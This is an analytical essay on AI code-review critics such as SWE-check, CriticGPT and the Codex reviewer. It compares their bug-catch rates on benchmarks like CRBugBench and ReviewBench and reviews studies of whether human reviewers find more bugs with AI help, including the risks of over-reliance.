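More recently, Feng and colleagues compared SWE-check, a specialist trained from a smaller open-source model, with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading general model in early 2026. On bugs from the same pipeline as its training data, SWE-check matched Opus's F1 score. On unfamiliar bugs from Cognition's own codebase, training only narrowed the F1 gap from 0.49 to 0.29. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, the remaining gap means that SWE-check reached at most 71% of Opus's score.

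These are Cognition's own tests, and the company doesn't say how many bugs they contained. They also use F1, which weights recall and precision equally, but Cognition trained SWE-check to raise a score that puts more weight on precision. SWE-check may therefore look somewhat better by that measure.

Its clearer advantage is speed. Feng and colleagues describe it as about ten times faster than the leading general models, and cheap enough to offer for free. Some of the speed comes from the model's smaller size rather than from training it to find bugs, and Feng and colleagues also credit companies such as Cerebras, whose services can generate thousands of tokens within seconds.

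### General models on 1,800 real bugs

General models have improved considerably since SWE-check's release. The October 2026 paper *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* uses "lights-off" to mean that AI writes and reviews code with little or no human supervision. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two private repositories at one large company.

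Each task contains a natural bug that people later confirmed. In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug before the change was merged. In the other half, the bug got past the reviewers and somebody fixed it later, so the researchers traced the fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug. They checked 40 of the mined bugs by hand and considered 37 valid.

A reviewing agent gets the repository, the change and its description, but no hint that there is a bug. It writes a list of comments, starting with the most serious. Three AI judges then decide by majority whether any of the first five describes the known bug. These are the percentages of bugs that some of the models caught, along with the average length and cost of a review:

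| Model | Caught by people before merge | Missed by people before merge | Average | Comments | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6 | 64.2 | 71.9 | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0 | 46.6 | 58.3 | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9 | 47.8 | 55.9 | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1 | 36.4 | 47.7 | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7 | 33.4 | 44.1 | 3.1 | $0.13 |

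Every model did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had missed. The detected bugs in OpenAI's CriticGPT results resemble the easier half of this benchmark, the bugs that reviewers had caught. A critic's score on bugs that people have already caught probably overestimates how well it would do on bugs they overlook.

Claude Opus 4.6, which SWE-check was meant to match in April, caught 47.7% of these bugs. Claude Opus 5, released in July, caught 71.9%, but much of that gain came from writing nearly three times as many comments. If only the first comment counts, the average rises from 36.2% to 42.3%, a gain of six points instead of 24. The benchmark doesn't penalise false alarms, so it is unclear how much more time developers would waste on them with Opus 5.

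The researchers also estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. Both figures depend on how they built the benchmark. People caught all the bugs in one half and none in the other, where Opus 5 caught 64.2%, so the combined figure is the average of 100% and 64.2%. A project with more or less careful reviewers would have a different mix of caught and missed bugs. Nobody reviewed the code together with the model for this estimate.

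Most failures happened after the agent had opened the right file. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and correctly described the bug in 56.2%. Some agents relied too much on descriptions of the code. In one task from Selenium, a browser automation tool, the code didn't do what its comment and the pull request's description said, and all the models accepted the faulty condition.

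Running the code might have exposed some of these mistakes, but agents did so in only 8% of their turns. In a task from yt-dlp, a program for downloading videos, Opus 5 retrieved about 25 archived web pages and ran the code that extracts their video IDs. The code worked on only two of the nine livestream pages that Opus 5 tested. The other models missed some of the bugs that Opus 5 found through this kind of experiment.

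Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on the company's private code. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible from the changed lines and their immediate surroundings, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference explained about a fifth of the drop. Another possible reason is that the models had seen some of the public projects during training, perhaps including later fixes. The private code could not have been in their training data, so the results on it are probably the better guide for a company with a large codebase of its own.

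### ReviewBench

GitHub's ReviewBench, which is used in some tests of Copilot code review, also measures false alarms. Zhou and Carderera de Diego built it from 219 GitHub pull requests, which come from 187 repositories and cover 19 programming languages. The sample is meant to be representative, but according to Help Net Security, they deliberately included fewer tiny changes to single files and more substantial changes, where a review is more useful.

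GitHub collected possible issues from human reviewers, later code changes, analysis tools and AI models, then merged duplicates and assessed each issue against the same criteria. Each benchmark score has two versions. The "grounded" version counts only issues on the resulting list, while the "augmented" version also counts unlisted findings that an AI judge considers valid.

Suppose the list for a pull request has four issues and a reviewer makes five comments. Two match the list, two describe real but unlisted problems, and one is false. Grounded recall is 2/4, or 50%. Grounded precision is 2/5, or 40%, but augmented precision is 4/5, or 80%. GitHub compares systems mainly by grounded recall, which avoids relying on the judge's opinion of unlisted findings but doesn't count false alarms.

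In a test reported by Help Net Security, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of ReviewBench's critical bugs, compared with 61.3% for the best single-model setup on an equal budget. This useful gain is equivalent to about an eighth of the critical bugs that the single-model setup missed, but the pair still missed about a third of all the critical bugs.

These scores may also overstate how many of all critical bugs the reviewers would find. AI models supplied some of the candidates for the list, so it may contain more of the bugs that models tend to find, and it leaves out any bug that none of GitHub's sources noticed. CRBugBench reduces this problem by relying on bugs that people reported or fixed. Because the two benchmarks use different kinds of bugs and different rules, the scores of 66.2% on one and 71.9% on the other don't show which reviewer is better.

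### Does special training still pay?

The comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT is still among the better evidence that special training helps, because both models started from the same checkpoint. OpenAI's later tests also suggest that it helps, since GPT-5-Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 when both had the same access to the repository. But a company deciding whether to train a critic also has to consider how quickly general models are improving. OpenAI spent several months collecting CriticGPT's training data. Between February and July 2026, general models gained 24 points on CRBugBench.

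Cheaper methods can also improve reviews. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* found that a prompt asking for more comprehensive findings, ranked by severity, raised GPT-5.6 Sol's catch rate by about five points at a similar cost. *OpenCodeReview* describes software built around a model specifically for code review. It achieved an F1-type score of 25.10% on AACR-Bench, compared with 11.57% for the same model in Claude Code, and used between a fifth and a fifteenth as many tokens as general coding agents.

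Such improvements can become obsolete when the model changes. The more comprehensive prompt barely helped Claude Opus 5, which already wrote long reviews. The benchmark's researchers suggest that developers of general models gradually build such behaviour into training. Developers may be doing the same with code review itself. OpenAI trained GPT-5-Codex specifically to review code and later merged its coding models into its general ones. If a general model has already been trained to review code, its high score doesn't show that such training is unnecessary.

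For a final check before a merge, a separately trained critic now seems hard to justify on catch rate alone. A team can wait ten minutes and pay $3 for Opus 5, which doesn't need a specially collected set of bugs. Cost isn't a strong argument for a separate critic either, because GPT-5 mini caught 44% of the bugs for about 13 cents per review.

Speed is a better argument for SWE-check. The fastest model on CRBugBench, Claude Haiku 4.5, took more than two minutes on average and caught only 33% of the bugs. According to Applied Compute's counts, most people who tried an early version of SWE-check had moved on to something else well before two minutes had passed. A critic that answers in seconds can catch a bug while the programmer is still working on the code, even if a slower reviewer would catch more. Cognition trained SWE-check for this use, and no general model in these tests was fast enough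 to replace it.

Special training might also help with private code, where general models lose much of their advantage. SWE-check isn't a good test of this, because it trained on public repositories and did worst on Cognition's own code. A company could instead train a critic on bugs from its own history, collected the way CRBugBench's tasks were. It would then need to compare the critic with its base model, given the same tools, on later bugs that neither had seen. Neither Cognition nor the benchmark's researchers have published such a comparison.

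## Whether people find more with a critic than without one

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help people judge code. In OpenAI's main test, contractors wrote more comprehensive critiques with CriticGPT's help than without it. But those critiques were no more comprehensive than the ones CriticGPT wrote alone, and the contractors helped mainly by removing false claims and nitpicks. Studies with other tools and tasks have found smaller benefits or none.

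### Contractors editing CriticGPT's critiques

The contractors in this test came from the same experienced pool as OpenAI's unassisted reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Some started with an empty review form. Others got a form that already contained the critic's comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. McAleese and colleagues found that these contractors often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

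Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them. These are the results on detected bugs:

| | People alone | CriticGPT alone | People with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive critiques | fewest | substantially more | about as many as CriticGPT alone |
| Hallucinated bugs and nitpicks | fewest | most | in between |
| Preferred to people alone | | 62.8% | 60.4% |

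The 69% interval for the teams' result is 58.0–62.8%, or roughly 56–65% at the 95% level. Both intervals are above 50%, so contractors preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones. The teams' figure is slightly lower than CriticGPT's own, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

The gain in comprehensiveness over unassisted people doesn't show that the critic helped anyone find bugs. A contractor who submitted the pre-filled form unchanged would have matched CriticGPT exactly, and would have seemed to gain a great deal from its help. Comparing assisted contractors with CriticGPT alone is more informative, because any difference there comes from the contractors' edits.

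The price-averaging function skips the first price, counts refunds and crashes on an empty list. Suppose the form contains CriticGPT's comments on the first two bugs, a complaint about a variable name, and the false claim that the index runs past the end of the list. The contractor runs the code, sees that the loop stops where it should, and deletes the false claim and the complaint about the name. The two remaining comments are true and useful, but the critique still omits the crash, which the contractor would have to find unaided.

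Contractors may also have deleted some correct comments and made up for it by adding others, which would leave comprehensiveness unchanged too. The published results don't separate the two effects. But additions were rare, so contractors can't have deleted many important comments.

Their editing was useful, because the teams balanced comprehensiveness against false claims better than CriticGPT could at any search setting. But teams also reported more hallucinated bugs than people working alone. Some false claims therefore got past contractors who probably wouldn't have made them unprompted, even though the contractors could run the code and had plenty of time. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinated bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. They don't give separate times for assisted and unassisted work, so it is unclear whether the critic saved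 any effort.

Another limitation is that the test measured the quality of critiques, while CriticGPT is meant to make the ratings used to train ChatGPT more accurate. The ideal experiment would train one model on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted ones, then compare the code the two models write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. But they note that a critic can remove some human biases and introduce its own, which may make training worse if they are consistent across the ratings.

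### A second look at "flawless" answers

In another test, CriticGPT (without the search procedure) critiqued a large subset of the ChatGPT answers, mostly not about code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate replication without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

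It is tempting to conclude that people notice four times as many serious problems with a critique. But the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT objected to, while the replication had no such filter. An invented example shows how much this could matter:

| | Answers | Answers a second rater would mark down without help | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All "flawless" answers | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |
| CriticGPT objects | 250 | 60 | 24% |
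| CriticGPT doesn't object | 750 | 0 | 0% |

In this scenario, CriticGPT only picks out the answers worth reviewing again, and that is enough to produce both published figures even though the critiques help nobody see a problem. In reality, the critiques probably also helped people see some of the problems. A fairer test would have a second group of contractors review the same 250 answers without the critiques.

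Even if selection explains the whole difference, knowing which answers to check again is useful, especially when most are fine. About three in four objections did not lead to a substantially lower rating, so contractors didn't simply agree with the critic. However, nobody knew the right rating in advance, so some of the 24% may be answers that contractors marked down because of a persuasive but mistaken critique.

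### Choosing the correct program

Competition problems allow a stricter test, because a test suite determines which programs are correct. McAleese and colleagues used problems similar to those in CodeContests and sampled ChatGPT many times on the hard ones, until they had both a program that passed and one that failed. Contractors saw the two programs, with a critique of each, and had 20 minutes to decide which was correct. They couldn't run the code.

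People did slightly better with the critiques, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The lack of a clear benefit deserves some weight because this is the only one of OpenAI's three tests that measures whether people reached the right answer.

McAleese and colleagues suspect the problem was an imbalance in computing power. They needed many attempts to get a correct program but used only one critique for each program, and the critic couldn't spot the remaining bugs. The critic was also an early version, about the size of GPT-4, and they didn't use the search procedure. If a critic raises two plausible problems with each program, it doesn't help the contractor choose between them, particularly when the contractor can't run either one.

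The contractors' accuracy fell sharply as the problems got harder, so a better critic had plenty of room to help. McAleese and colleagues expected this kind of test to become more useful as models improved. A current model would probably be a much better critic, but the programs that people find hard to judge would also come from a better model.

### An experiment with 29 professional developers

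The most careful experiment outside OpenAI, reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), found less benefit. In it, 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience reviewed Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a stopwatch, a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had injected 48 issues into these programs, avoiding obvious ones such as crashes.

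Each developer was supposed to review three programs, each under a different condition. In one, they wrote a review from scratch. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT Plus, which used GPT-4 with a simple prompt. In the third, they started from a review that covered every injected issue. The researchers had written this complete review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that it was automatically generated. It stood in for a future tool that misses nothing. The final analysis had 24 reviews per condition. The figures are averages except where stated, and the fourth row follows from the ones above it:

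| | No draft | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft | | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Draft issues the developer kept | | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues the developer added | 7.7 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Injected issues found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time taken | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

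Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported about four more issues than those who started without one, but found no more of the injected ones. Two independent developers rated the severity of all the issues from 1 to 3. The injected issues averaged 2.2, the additional issues that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional issues averaged 1.6. So ChatGPT's help mostly added minor issues. One program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of 16, and ChatGPT's review didn't mention it.

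The developers didn't save time either. Reviews with a draft took longer on average, though the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers spent the extra time reading, understanding and checking the draft's comments. They had to do this even with the complete review, because they couldn't otherwise know that every comment was right.

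ChatGPT's draft covered 42% of the injected issues on average, and developers without a draft found about half. If developers with the draft had also found half of the remaining 58%, their final reviews would have covered 71%. Their reviews covered 50%, so they found only about 14% of the issues the draft had missed. This calculation is rough because it mixes an average with medians and assumes that developers kept every injected issue the draft had found. The issues ChatGPT missed may have been hard for people too, but developers with a draft also concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for developers without a draft.

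An existing comment doesn't always narrow a reviewer's search. Tufano and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, with 85 participants, in which seeing other people's comments helped reviewers find certain types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment about one unchecked input might well prompt a reviewer to look for others.

The lack of a benefit is also uncertain. Based on the published regression results, the odds of finding an injected issue with ChatGPT's help could plausibly be anywhere from half to twice the odds without it. If people find 50% of the issues unaided, they could find anywhere from 33% to 67% with help. Tufano and colleagues warn that the study may have been too small. The results are better evidence against a large improvement than against a moderate one.

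### How this experiment differs from OpenAI's

| | McAleese and colleagues | Tufano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | CriticGPT, trained to write critiques | ChatGPT with a one-sentence prompt |
| Reviewers | contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers | professional developers |
| Code | short answers by ChatGPT | complete small programs, mostly written by people |
| Known problems | bugs that a contractor had already caught | injected issues, most of them about maintainability |
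| Main measure | other contractors' comparisons of critiques | share of injected issues found |

Some of these differences favour CriticGPT, which was trained for the task and reviewed shorter code. The measures also differ. Contractors who compare critiques can give credit for any real problem, while the share of injected issues found counts only those issues. Depending on the language, between 64% and 78% of the injected issues were problems such as duplicated code, unclear structure or misleading documentation, rather than faults in what the program does. OpenAI's contractors might therefore have called many of this experiment's "high-severity issues" nitpicks.

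The results are nevertheless more compatible than they look. In each case, people with a draft did about as well as the better of the two would have done alone:

| Draft | People alone | Draft alone | People with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT's critique | less comprehensive | more comprehensive | like the draft |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% of injected issues | 42% | 50% |
| The complete review | 50% of injected issues | 100% | usually 100% |

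This would explain why OpenAI found a large gain and Tufano and colleagues found none. CriticGPT was more thorough than the contractors, so they gained by adopting its comments. ChatGPT's review covered slightly fewer of the important issues than the developers found on their own, so they gained little by adopting it. Neither experiment showed a person and a model together finding clearly more than the better of the two found alone.

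Adding human and machine discoveries together assumes that people with a model's help still catch everything they would catch without it. In the open-source part of the benchmark from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, people caught half of the bugs and Claude Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the other half, which adds up to 82.1%. If reviewers search less widely when they can see a model's comments, the true figure will be lower.

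### Automated review at a company

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied the ordinary work of software teams at Beko, a home appliance maker. Beko had adopted a review bot based on Qodo PR-Agent, an open-source tool, with GPT-4 as the model. The study analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which came after the bot was introduced. Human reviewers could still comment.

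Beko's developers had to label each of the bot's comments when they dealt with it. They marked 73.8% of 1,408 comments as resolved, meaning they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% as "won't fix", meaning the comment was wrong or impossible to implement. Of 22 practitioners surveyed, 14 thought the bot had slightly improved code quality.

The labels may overstate how useful the bot's comments were, because developers had to choose one and "resolved" was an easy choice. I calculate from the percentages that about 1,040 comments were labelled "resolved". Cihan and colleagues counted only 88 commits between the bot's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after the first human comment. These numbers don't contradict each other, because one commit can address many comments, but the researchers acknowledge that some developers may have used the label carelessly.

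Pull requests took longer to close after the bot arrived, and the number of human comments hardly changed. The averages conceal large differences between projects:

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
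| AI services | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

The management platform was the only project that became faster, and it was also where human reviewers almost stopped commenting. The bot may have raised the points they would have made, or they may have looked less carefully because it had already reviewed the code. The study didn't count the bugs that surfaced after the merge, which could help distinguish these explanations.

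The study also compared pull requests before and after the bot's introduction, without a comparison group of similar projects that didn't use it. Part of the later period fell in the summer, when many developers were on holiday and work slowed. The increase in closing time may therefore have little to do with the bot. If the bot did cause it, the delay could still be worthwhile, since fixing a real bug takes time. The study is good evidence that developers used many of the comments and that the bot didn't replace human reviewers overall, but it doesn't show much about how many bugs the company avoided.

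### The missing experiments with newer models

Both of these studies used GPT-4, and critics have improved greatly since then. No controlled experiment seems to have measured how many bugs people find with and without a 2025 or 2026 critic. In October 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cited the same two studies to warn against trusting AI reviews too much. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a study of how reviewers judge AI-written pull requests, calls for controlled experiments on whether reviewers rely too heavily on automated results.

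Newer research covers related questions. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a review assistant at WirelessCar, a Swedish company. One showed its review immediately, and the other waited for the developer to ask. Developers generally preferred to see the AI review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which version helped them find more bugs, and Tufano and colleagues' results give some reason to worry about showing the AI review first.

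*Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which developers patch security vulnerabilities with a model's help, which tests repair rather than review. The paper also summarises a study by Steenhoek and colleagues, who watched 17 professional developers use a bug-detection plugin on their own companies' code. Only 18% of its alerts were useful without significant problems. The plugin combined GPT-4 with an older, smaller model, so a current system should do better. Still, a tool can look much worse when people use it on code they know.

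People and models may complement each other in code review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared 447 comments by human reviewers on 179 pull requests with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT made the same point as the human reviewer in only 10% of cases. It also raised many points that the reviewers hadn't, and about 40% of these were meaningful, so a combined review could cover far more than either one. However, the suggestions were about improving the code in general, not only bugs, and ChatGPT and the human reviewers worked separately. The researchers leave controlled experiments on people and models working together to future work.

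Large surveys and collections of pull requests can't show whether people find more with a critic either, because nobody assigns the AI reviewer at random. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 people and found that 82% had used AI to review code. The results don't support the idea that AI review removes the extra reviewing work that AI-written code creates. But developers with the most code to review may also be the most likely to use AI, which could hide a real benefit. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 GitHub projects, before and after they began using AI reviewers. Over the same years, developers began to write much of their code with AI, so a change in review quality could have several causes.

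A simple experiment could test whether people find more bugs with a critic. Developers could review changes with known natural bugs, such as those in CRBugBench, either alone, with a critic's comments from the start, or with the comments only after submitting their own. Comparing their results with the critic's own score on the same changes would show whether the people added anything. A few hundred reviews would give a much clearer answer than the 72 that Tufano and colleagues analysed.

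### How often authors act on Codex's comments

Without such an experiment, companies mostly rely on how developers respond to a critic's comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors change their code after 46% of the Codex reviewer's comments on the cloud agent's pull requests and 53% of those on people's. By comparison, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, a significantly lower rate than for people's suggestions. This comparison favors Codex because its comments count if the author changes the code in any way in response, whereas a suggestion counts as adopted only if the developer uses the proposed code. Open-source maintainers may also feel freer to ignore a bot than employees whose company built it.

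The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud agent writes. If each of those got one comment, 17 in every 100 pull requests would change as a result. The number could be higher if some get several comments, but it can't exceed 36. That is a substantial effect on a codebase, assuming the changes are improvements.

The response rate can't show whether the comments are correct, since code authors may comply with a mistaken comment just to move on. Trębacz and colleagues mention that authors at OpenAI often make the change with Codex's help. In those cases, a model may have written, criticised and repaired the code, and the human author's decision is a weaker check than the word "author" suggests.

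More importantly, the rate has no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether people find more bugs with Codex than without it. A test, a human reviewer or the author, on a second look, would have found some of the bugs behind these changes anyway. The rate also leaves out bugs that neither Codex nor anyone else noticed, including any that people overlooked because Codex hadn't flagged them. OpenAI could measure the net effect by withholding the comments from a random sample of low-risk pull requests and counting how many later needed a bug fix.

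### Relying too much on the critic

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and want developers to use the Codex reviewer to support their own judgement, not replace it. A practitioner at Beko said reviewers there might assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people in fields such as aviation have both overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag and acted on its incorrect advice. Psychologists call these errors automation bias, and both also occur in code review. Developers with a draft review from ChatGPT found few of the issues it had missed, and contractors left some of CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs in their critiques.

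How much this matters depends on the critic. Suppose that a reviewer working alone finds 50% of bugs, but finds only 10% of the ones a critic has missed:

| The critic catches | Together, if the reviewer stays as careful | Together, with less care |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 37% |
| 45% | 73% | 51% |
| 70% | 85% | 73% |

With the weakest critic, the careless reviewer does worse than with no critic. With the strongest, over-reliance still loses most of what the reviewer could have contributed, but the result is well above 50%. These figures are invented, on the assumption that the bugs the critic misses are no harder to find than the others. Better critics therefore make over-reliance less harmful on average. They probably also make it more common, since people have little reason to keep checking when a tool is nearly always right.

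Warnings may not be enough to keep people from relying too much on a model. *Helpful or Harmful?* cites an experiment by Serafini and colleagues with 76 participants, in which a manipulated version of ChatGPT recommended MD5, an insecure way of protecting data. Participants relied too much on ChatGPT despite warnings.

Changing the order of work seems more promising. Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers see the automated review only after finishing their own, so that it can't influence where they look. This wouldn't save any time, and developers might not like it, given what those at WirelessCar preferred, but a team could reserve it for risky changes. The author of a change could also run the critic before anyone else sees the code, as many of OpenAI's engineers do with the Codex reviewer. The human reviewer then wouldn't see the critic's comments, though knowing that it had already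 checked the code could still make them less careful.
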